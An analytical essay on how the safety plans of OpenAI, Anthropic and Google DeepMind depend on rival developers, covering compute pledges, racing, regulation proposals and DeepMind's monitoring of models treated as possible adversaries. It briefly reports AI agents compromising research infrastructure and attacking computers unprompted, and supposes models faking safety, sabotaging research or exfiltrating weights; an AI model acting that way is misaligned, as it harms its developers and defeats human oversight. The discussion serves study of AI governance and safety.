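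In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

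The original wording only weakly supports this account. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the pledged computing power was never meant only for the superalignment team. But it was meant for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI described work on the safety of current models as a separate activity in the announcement. If testing current chatbots counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep the revised promise without doing what it first described. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total has since grown tenfold, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount is now 2% of the total.

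One promise is not enough to judge all of OpenAI's promises, but this one was unusually specific, included a number, and was made to people inside the company who relied on it. Rivals and governments have less basis for judging OpenAI's promises to share its methods or assist another project. Saunders blamed industry-wide incentives and concluded that the solution had to come from policy.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

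OpenAI kept the goal of automating research after it closed the superalignment team. On a livestream in 2025, Pachocki predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern level. Its system could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

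The new goal is a general AI researcher meant to advance both deep learning and alignment, whereas in 2023 Leike and Sutskever wanted one for alignment. The new target date, March 2028, is about eight months after the date by which they hoped to have solved the whole alignment problem.

There is no finished method for anyone to adopt yet. OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to get safely to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems drive the development of better AI systems. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common among developers until shared safety standards were in place.

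Pachocki also said that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice, so his account matches the dilemma in the racing models.

OpenAI has shown that it can slow down for a short time. In the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. This shows on a small scale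 why limiting one system may do little to slow AI development overall, and work could shift between companies in the same way.

### Do the later documents fill the gap?

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and to share safety research, lessons about new risks, and ways to reduce racing. It compared such standards to building codes and fire standards, but the comparison leaves out that builders generally have to follow these codes by law.

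OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American legislation published in June, is more practical. It would make clear that developers may legally collaborate on safety, which would remove one obstacle to adoption. Government agencies couldn't use frontier systems that hadn't had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that refused evaluation would lose some customers. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

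However, the centre could only recommend changes, not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. By contrast, the inspector that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had imagined in 2023 could restrict deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, also found that the obligations the blueprint lists actually form a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI didn't state.

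OpenAI's position had hardened by September. Pachocki wanted companies' own safety policies to become widely mandated requirements for continuing development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, accepted in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough". He asked for mandatory national rules and international standards for when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would start work with other developers on voluntary standards without waiting for governments.

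These are requests to other people, so they don't settle what OpenAI would do if a rival refused. Altman came closest to an answer in July 2026, when he proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and give access to AI technology to the countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identified enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see little of how developers train their models. Withholding access would put pressure on a country without advanced AI of its own, but much less on a rival with a comparable system.

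The later documents also address non-proliferation, which the 2023 plan barely touched. In the blueprint, OpenAI supports mandatory protection of unreleased weights against theft and stronger export controls on advanced chips. Yet Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. He wants the federal rules to cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems, without indirectly restricting open models. A model just below the frontier at that time could therefore spread freely, even if it was as capable as the systems that worry OpenAI today.

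OpenAI's main answer to this is defence. Lehane cites Brockman's idea of a limited period in which defenders can use the best AI to secure important systems before powerful offensive capabilities spread. Pachocki thinks the need for such defences is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness. In practice, if a rival refuses to slow down, OpenAI has a reason to keep going too.

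## What does Anthropic's strategy expect other developers to do?

Anthropic's strategy has always depended more openly on other developers than OpenAI's superalignment plan did. At first Anthropic expected rivals to adopt its safety methods largely by choice, once it had shown that the methods worked and that a business could afford them. In 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began asking for laws that would require rivals to adopt such methods.

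### Three scenarios for how hard safety is

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divided this range into three scenarios, and Anthropic's success depends on different people in each.

| How hard safety turns out to be | Anthropic's role | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Help reduce ordinary harms and misuse | Policymakers, universities and civil society |
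| Hard but possible | Find safe training methods and spread them | Other frontier developers |
| Close to impossible | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm | Governments and other institutions able to stop development |

If safety is easy, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, so a rival that ignores Anthropic is unlikely to lose control of its systems. The remaining dangers include misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic thought it might then turn to helping policymakers with *structural risks*, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and can't be prevented by any single developer.

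Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the middle scenario, which is also the one that depends on what rivals do. It suggested that developers may invest more in safety if alignment research makes models more valuable to people, so Matuschak's complaint that the essay ignores incentives is slightly too strong. This incentive could spread methods that improve the product, but it gives a rival no reason to adopt a method that only delays a launch, such as months of extra testing.

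If safety is close to impossible, the evidence has to persuade people who may see nothing wrong. Anthropic conceded that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests could be safe or could be pretending to be safe, and Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to tell which without *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic might therefore have to warn about systems that seem to work well and make its rivals a lot of money.

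Anthropic also wrote that it should always act as though it might be in this scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Stopping would be a bigger step than sounding the alarm, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone else stop.

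### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic's founders wanted to do safety research that they thought required the most advanced models. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic gave several reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
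- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Using another company's model through an ordinary interface wouldn't be enough, Anthropic argued, because interpretability and training experiments require developing the systems in-house.

Anthropic acknowledged that its research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally didn't publish work that simply made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research first. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

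These are good reasons to stay near the frontier but not to lead it, because a company a few months behind could study nearly the same problems. Amodei's more recent argument, from November 2026, does favour leading. He said that the company in front has more influence to raise others' standards, although being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he added that a company that is behind still has this influence, but less of it.

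After the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of criticisms, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of influence the *race to the top*, by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them. He doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Its practices attract staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Its detailed, published analyses of risk help the public and governments oversee the whole industry.

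Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

This explains more concretely than the 2023 essay why rivals would follow, and the mechanism works even if they don't care about safety. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the mechanism but worried that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what applicants value.

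The pressure also probably works best when adopting a practice would hurt a rival less than losing the staff would. A company might publish a longer safety report to keep good researchers, but it's hard to imagine it delaying its main product by four months for the same reason. In the hypothetical race, the rival with impatient investors would face that choice. The government-backed rival may recruit in another country and never compete with Anthropic for the same people.

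### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, which gives his personal view rather than company policy, is much more specific about what the example should include. He divides the work into three chapters, based on how close the company's best models are to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could replace people in any job suited to remote work, including AI research.

1. Preparation, before transformative AI. The company stays near the frontier, learns to align the first transformative systems, and builds safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if those systems tried to cause it.
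2. "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", when the best models are transformative but not yet dramatically superhuman. They do much of the safety research. Before this period ends, the company has to solve the core alignment problem completely, or solve something almost as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control.
3. Life after transformative AI, when the best models are broadly superhuman. Bowman gave this chapter no tasks, because he hoped none would be left for the company.

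In the first chapter, Bowman required alignment methods to be reasonably efficient and to work for products the company could release widely. He thought a developer might get by with aligning only an in-house research assistant under heavy expert monitoring, but that this would leave the developer in a very delicate situation. At OpenAI, Leike had been willing to accept a large loss of performance in that kind of assistant. Bowman's requirement matters a great deal for adoption because rivals also have products to sell, so a method that meets it is much more useful to them.

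Bowman saw Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as another way to influence the industry. If the company stayed at or near the frontier while being demonstrably safe, it would be hard to argue that its level of safety was impossible or commercially impractical. The policy had to be strict enough to prevent unacceptable risks without forcing a clearly unwarranted pause, which would cost a lot and damage the company's credibility. A policy that was too vague would set a poor example for others.

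He proposed checking the policy with what he called the LeCun Test, presumably after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of catastrophe. The test is to imagine that another frontier developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, Anthropic should still feel reassured that this developer will behave safely, or at least that any failure will be very visible. Similarly, cybersecurity standards give some protection even to a company that doesn't expect an attack.

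This is a demanding test of whether a policy would work if a rival used it, but it assumes the rival has already agreed to be bound. It can't show why a sceptical company would sign up, or what would stop that company from dropping the policy later. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, the third version of Anthropic's own policy no longer includes its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

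Bowman found it hard to see how the policy could pass without outside judges. He called the lack of widely respected organisations able to assess a developer's safety claims the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address. These organisations would need to be so trusted that a developer would look highly suspicious if it avoided all of them. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators employee-like access, which partly meets this need. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the evaluators' role as verifying practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment, whereas Bowman's judges would have had the final decision on releases.

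### Protecting weights and research secrets

Bowman's plan also covered non-proliferation, mainly by preventing theft from Anthropic. He expected early transformative AI to need protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, which was roughly the most the company could provide without seriously interfering with its research and products. In the second chapter, Anthropic would also have to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states, probably by disconnecting some systems from outside networks and greatly restricting researchers' access.

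In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt thought the strongest protection should come earlier. He thought a system that makes AI research more than five times as productive already needs to be secure against a determined state. Earlier protection matters because a thief could use such a system to build the next one. Greenblatt accepted that the extra security would be a large burden, especially if a company had to introduce it quickly.

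Research secrets may be harder to protect than weights. Bowman pointed out that a few sentences can describe an important finding, and staff who leave will remember it. This makes it harder to share safety methods without the secrets, because the same employees may know both. Bowman wanted to protect these secrets so that Anthropic could stay in or near the lead. Protecting them may also slow the spread of dangerous systems, but only until someone else makes the same discovery.

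Bowman didn't expect the whole industry to keep the risks under control indefinitely, so he wanted Anthropic to help governments and others strengthen their defences, for instance by improving the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This is the closest the essay comes to a plan for a rival that refuses to be careful. He also wanted the company to prepare for pausing its own development, a step that could threaten its survival, but he didn't discuss what rivals would do during a pause.

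### Greenblatt's request for an exit plan

Greenblatt asked for an exit plan because Bowman hoped to leave the big decisions in the third chapter to governments and other institutions, some of which may not exist yet. Greenblatt thought that even if developers solved alignment perfectly before handing over those decisions, somebody could easily end up building vastly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between the first transformative systems and vastly superhuman ones. During the delay, developers would work on systems about as capable as top human experts, making them trustworthy enough for people to rely on their judgement. Those systems would then have more than three years to help decide what to do next.

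A delay that long requires control over rivals. Greenblatt wanted AI systems to do much of the work of finding ways to verify agreements and reward those who joined. In the discussion afterward, he suggested that the American government and its allies should stop anyone from building AI that is qualitatively smarter than humans. He doubted that companies could do this alone.

One objection was that the American government might be neither willing nor able to enforce a worldwide halt. This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's plan, but Bowman's plan also needs capable institutions and gives them less time to prepare. Another objection was that a company's views will matter much less once governments take over. Greenblatt answered that officials will probably ask the people who are writing plans now. That seems right, and it's a good reason for a company to describe the handover in more detail.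 Greenblatt admitted that he had no very good proposals for making the expert-level systems trustworthy, so his exit plan has a large gap as well.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics have made this charge since the beginning. Matuschak's notes quote Oliver at Lightcone, who described the strategy as doing a lot of capability research to get a seat at the table, then being more careful than everyone else there. He thought the plan relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust the company was just another competitor in an AI arms race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a harsher version of the charge when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

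Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is in two races, one on safety and one on capabilities, and draws other developers into both. Competitors copy some of its safety practices, but they also have to keep up with its models. If, as he believes, even the best current safety practices are far from sufficient, this is a bad trade. Amodei accepts that a company can exert influence from second place, so Anthropic could slow down somewhat and still keep some influence.

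Amodei's standard is that the overall risk should be lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. By the earlier arithmetic, four rivals with an independent 5% risk each create an overall risk of 18.5%. Adding a careful fifth company with a 0.5% risk raises this to 19.0%. To offset its own risk, the fifth company only has to reduce each rival's risk from 5% to just under 4.9%. If its example reduces each rival's risk to 4%, the overall risk falls to 15.5%. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk to 6% each, the overall risk rises to 22.3%. The result depends almost entirely on how the careful company affects the others, which is very hard to measure.

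Anthropic can point to some sacrifices for safety. Amodei's reply to Calvin listed support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, strict safeguards against biological misuse, and a delay to its Mythos model. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. Both lists can be accurate, and neither settles the question, since a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still speed up the race.

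*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* also argues in Anthropic's defence that if large language models turn out not to lead to AGI, the company's research will be less useful, but its contribution to the race will also be less dangerous. This is a fair point about that scenario, but it is less reassuring now that AI is helping to build its successors, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

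In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a largely critical essay, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If that's right, Anthropic would be relying on its rivals to hold back at the most dangerous point.

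### From setting an example to asking for laws

Through 2025, Anthropic mainly asked governments to make developers disclose more. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that laws written before the risks were clear might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. He now considered the risks clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, independent experts would test models above a threshold of computing power, the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks, and developers would have to protect their model weights.

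Anthropic's position on pausing changed more slowly. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that, in a June 2026 post, *When AI Builds Itself*, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. heise online's *Skynet scenario* reported that Anthropic expected to use that option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) quoted the fuller condition, that several well-resourced developers in several countries would stop on the same terms. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead.

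Anthropic expects a "race to the top" in which rivals adopt its practices when doing so helps them recruit staff or win customers, but it didn't expect them to join it in a pause.

By September, Amodei had concluded that developers must improve AI more slowly, because AI was now speeding up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers during a test without instructions to do so. He still thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

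His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because such agreements can be legally difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, although endorsing the plan is much easier than slowing down.

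UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei outlined federal legislation in November and wrote that only law could ensure widespread compliance. Under one of his proposals, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called very substantial given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

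Some critics don't trust Anthropic to help write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company that is winning makes the proposal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules will protect established companies from new ones. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, but it wouldn't help a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

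Anthropic's lobbying gives these critics some support. Calvin's list included a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. By his account, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The later position is much better suited to controlling a rival that refuses to cooperate.

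Amodei doesn't expect Chinese developers to follow Anthropic's example voluntarily. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express points out that this means slowing down while trying to widen the American lead. A lead could give American developers more time to be careful, but a Chinese developer trying to catch up would have little reason to slow down with them.

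## What does Google DeepMind say its own measures cannot secure?

Of the three companies' main technical plans, Google DeepMind's is the most explicit about what a single developer can't do. Shah and colleagues spend most of their April 2025 paper on methods a company can apply to its own systems. But they warn that some of these methods may achieve little if other developers don't use them, and that addressing some dangers requires new institutions.

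### Four kinds of harm

They sort severe harms by what drives them, because that largely determines which safeguards would help.

| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses AI to cause harm | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
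| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No, because ordinary safety engineering should usually be enough |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully | Humanity gradually loses control as AI takes over political and economic decisions | No, because each risk needs its own approach, often with new norms or institutions |

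The categories overlap. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

The plan to prevent misuse starts with testing whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, limits the riskiest capabilities to vetted users, and protects the weights from theft. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. Because a real attacker might put in much more effort, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Removing the dangerous capability would be better, but researchers hadn't found a reliable way to do it.

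Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the right goals. As in OpenAI's superalignment plan, AI would help people judge work they can't evaluate unaided, which Shah and colleagues call *amplified oversight*. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers. Shah and colleagues would also look for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those.

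The developer designs the second line of defence on the assumption that the training has failed. It treats the model like an employee who might be working against the company, so it restricts what the model can access and monitors what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.

### Why the plan assumes steady progress

All of this depends on anticipating dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and not so large that a model goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

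The cited evidence is decent but imprecise. In one study, researchers predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Researchers in another study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. A 20-point error could easily hide whether a model needs extra safeguards.

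The assumption also leaves open how fast progress will be in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and capabilities would grow with it. Shah and colleagues consider a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Growth then depends on a ratio, *r*, which measures the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. The best data come from computer chess, where *r* is estimated at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for.

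Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that in practice this would mean developers checking, at shorter and shorter intervals, that their safeguards will hold for the next stretch of progress. If the first doubling of research effort took six months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the fifth would take about 11 days. People couldn't design and test new safeguards that quickly, so AI systems would have to do much of the safety research.

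This brings the plan closer to its competitors' plans, although automating alignment research isn't its main aim. Filan contrasted the paper with Bowman's checklist, which centers on automating safety research, and asked whether the difference was real. Albanie replied that Google DeepMind's portfolio was more diversified but would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated sharply. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that AI is speeding up their research, so the difference has probably narrowed.

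### What the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues set aside novel risks from superintelligence. They argue that nobody yet knows which new capabilities a superintelligent system would have, and that safeguards are much easier to design once people know. Like Leike at OpenAI, they expect each aligned system to help align the next, a process they call *bootstrapping*.

Only the first line of defence, alignment, makes bootstrapping possible, because an aligned model will try to align its successor. A misaligned model under close monitoring may be unable to cause a disaster, but it could still do poor or sabotaged research that people can't easily check. A rival that adopted only Google DeepMind's monitoring might therefore run its current system safely but have no trustworthy help with aligning the next one.

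Albanie said progress would have to stop if developers couldn't make a strong enough case that it was safe to continue. That rule is sensible for one company, but it doesn't stop the others. Albanie expected the difficulty of trusting automated safety research to be one of the most likely reasons for a halt. The company might therefore have to stop just when AI was improving fastest and its lead was hardest to keep.

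### What Google DeepMind can secure alone

Google DeepMind can control who uses its models, what its own AI agents can reach, and how many employees have access to the weights. It can also decide not to release a model. These measures protect the world from Google DeepMind's systems regardless of what anyone else does. As long as no rival has a comparable system, they may be nearly all the protection needed.

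Even this control has gaps. Researchers have shown that someone using a model through its ordinary interface can gradually extract approximate weights or details of its design. An attacker might also recreate a model by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Shah and colleagues thought a model's refusals might limit how well distillation copies dangerous capabilities in particular, but they didn't claim to have ruled out such copying.

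The plan for misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models built by a few central developers. Shah and colleagues accept that this might stop being true. If a dangerous capability came from combining several easily reproduced components, an attacker could rebuild the protected component without its safeguards. The capability could then spread even if Google DeepMind guarded its own models perfectly.

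### What fails if other developers don't follow

In discussing their paper's limitations, Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work. They give the example of an attacker who switches to a less secure system. Protecting the weights still keeps something valuable from thieves, but refusing a request or vetting the person who makes it does much less good if a rival's model will help anyone who asks. Refusals and vetting still drive away some of Google DeepMind's customers and take up staff time, so the company has a growing reason to relax them.

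The introduction gives a similar warning about misalignment. If one developer races ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". Shah and colleagues cite the race model by Armstrong and colleagues here. They say only that races *can* make one company's actions ineffective.

Attackers can already break a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless, and if they put each question to a different company's model, no company would see the whole project. Albanie told Filan that the approach doesn't explicitly handle harm that builds up piece by piece across many actors, perhaps using different developers' systems. Detecting such harm would probably require the companies to compare records or let an outside body do so, and one company can't arrange either by itself.

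Competition can make mistakes more dangerous, although Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as the easier problem. They think an accidental catastrophe is most plausible in science, where AI might develop a technology without recognising how harmful it is, and in the military, where competition might lead commanders to deploy AI despite the risks. One of their remedies is to keep AI out of decisions with extreme stakes. They cite, for example, the leaders of the United States and China affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the paper's clearest example of rivals agreeing to hold back, and the rivals were governments rather than AI developers.

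### What it can only help with

Shah and colleagues give structural risks about a page. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, misinformation that weakens democracy, and deniable attacks that upset the balance between countries. They doubt that a single technical solution exists for all or even most of these risks. What should count as a solution may be a political question, which an AI company has no special authority to answer.

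They do think alignment research can help. If developers can train a model to follow almost any goal, regulators can require it to follow rules too vague for ordinary software to follow. For instance, a law could require AI systems not to manipulate voters, without listing every form of manipulation. But someone still has to pass the law and check that developers obey it.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as developing slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. This is in tension with their discussion of acceleration, where they cite an estimate that AI is more likely than not to produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, institutions might have two years to make adjustments that normally take twenty.

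*Societal readiness* is the paper's main answer to dangerous capabilities that spread anyway. It means using AI to strengthen society's defences, so that causing severe harm stays difficult even for someone with a capable AI system. The paper suggests:

- helping power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure patch their software;
- looking for signs of a new epidemic in public data, or in genetic fragments found in wastewater;
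- reducing false alarms in the systems that detect cyberattacks;
- labelling AI-generated content and building tools against scams and misinformation.

These defences work whichever developer's system the attacker uses, which is a big advantage over refusals and user checks. But like the defences discussed earlier, they depend on other people installing the fixes and acting on the warnings. The paper gives no budget, schedule or target for any of this, so it's hard to tell how much protection the company expects to provide.

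Filan suggested that releasing models also prepares society, since people learn what AI can do and how worried to be. Albanie agreed that this was one of the most effective ways to prepare society at present, but said it had clear trade-offs. One trade-off is that attackers can start using a model as soon as the public can learn from it.

Google DeepMind can also help build agreement on standards, which is one of the paper's stated purposes. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post published with the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) said the company was sharing practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and working with AI institutes on safety testing. Researchers can also deliberately create misaligned models and show them to officials, which gives governments and developers shared evidence. These efforts may persuade an undecided rival, but they give Google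 DeepMind no power over one that has looked at the evidence and disagrees.

### Dickens's chain of conditions

Michael Dickens (2026) raised a different objection in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He thought Google's plan was the best from any frontier AI company, but that it required too many things to go right at once. He listed eight conditions and argued that the plan fails if any of them is false. The table gives a probability for each.

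| Condition | Chance | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps | 85% | 85% |
| There is enough time to work out safeguards once stronger capabilities appear | 80% | 68% |
| Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous | 85% | 58% |
| Tests reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist | 90% | 52% |
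| The AI used to align later systems is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | 80% | 42% |
| Google gives alignment research enough computing power, even if other uses are more profitable | 75% | 31% |
| AI useful enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten human survival | 85% | 27% |
| Strong AI can solve alignment without being superintelligent | 90% | 24% |

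The percentages are illustrative and don't come from Dickens. Each is the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do. Every condition is likely, but the chance that all eight hold is only 24%. If each figure were 95%, that chance would still be only 66%.

Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results can easily exaggerate the danger, because the conditions may hold or fail together. Slow progress, for example, would leave more time for safeguards and also make dangerous capabilities easier to test for. If the percentages in the table were separate estimates, the chance that all eight conditions hold could be as high as 75%, the figure for the least likely condition.

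A failed condition also needn't lead to a catastrophe. If there isn't enough time to work out safeguards, the company can stop, as Albanie said it would have to. The danger is that nobody notices the failure, or that the company carries on despite it.

The main reply to Dickens is that the paper was meant as a research agenda, not a full plan. Shah and colleagues describe it as a research agenda with many open problems. Albanie also called it a research agenda, and he thought it highly likely that they would revise the approach within five years. A research agenda has to cover which problems deserve work, but it can reasonably leave out what the company would do if the work failed.

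That is a good defence of the researchers but a weaker one of Google, which still needs an answer to that question, even if it comes from someone else. Dickens wants AI companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and he wants governments to require plans for a range of scenarios. However, he drafted most of the essay soon after the paper appeared, and in June 2026 he wasn't sure whether it still described the companies' plans accurately.

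He proposes using several approaches that depend on different conditions. He says Google already does some of this, because its monitoring is meant to work even if alignment training fails. For example, take the fifth condition in the table. If training has a 60% chance of producing an aligned system, and people would spot the problem in half of the remaining cases, the chance of meeting that condition rises to 80%.

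None of the eight conditions concerns other developers. Dickens says the plan depends on many more conditions than he lists. For the world as a whole, the most important one missing is probably that every other capable developer is also careful enough. All eight listed conditions could hold at Google and a rival could still cause the catastrophe. If there were a 50% chance that all of them would be careful enough, the 24% in the table would fall to 12%. Better research at Google could raise most of the figures in the table, but it would raise that 50% much less.

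### What the company has said since

When the paper came out, Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, said that AGI "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*. Dragan and colleagues said that a coordinated international approach to governance is critical. Neither statement covered who should regulate or what should happen to a developer that refused to comply.

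In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably only a few years away. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the United States to set up a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The Decoder reported that he modelled it on FINRA, an American financial regulator, and that the industry would fund it. Model testing would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

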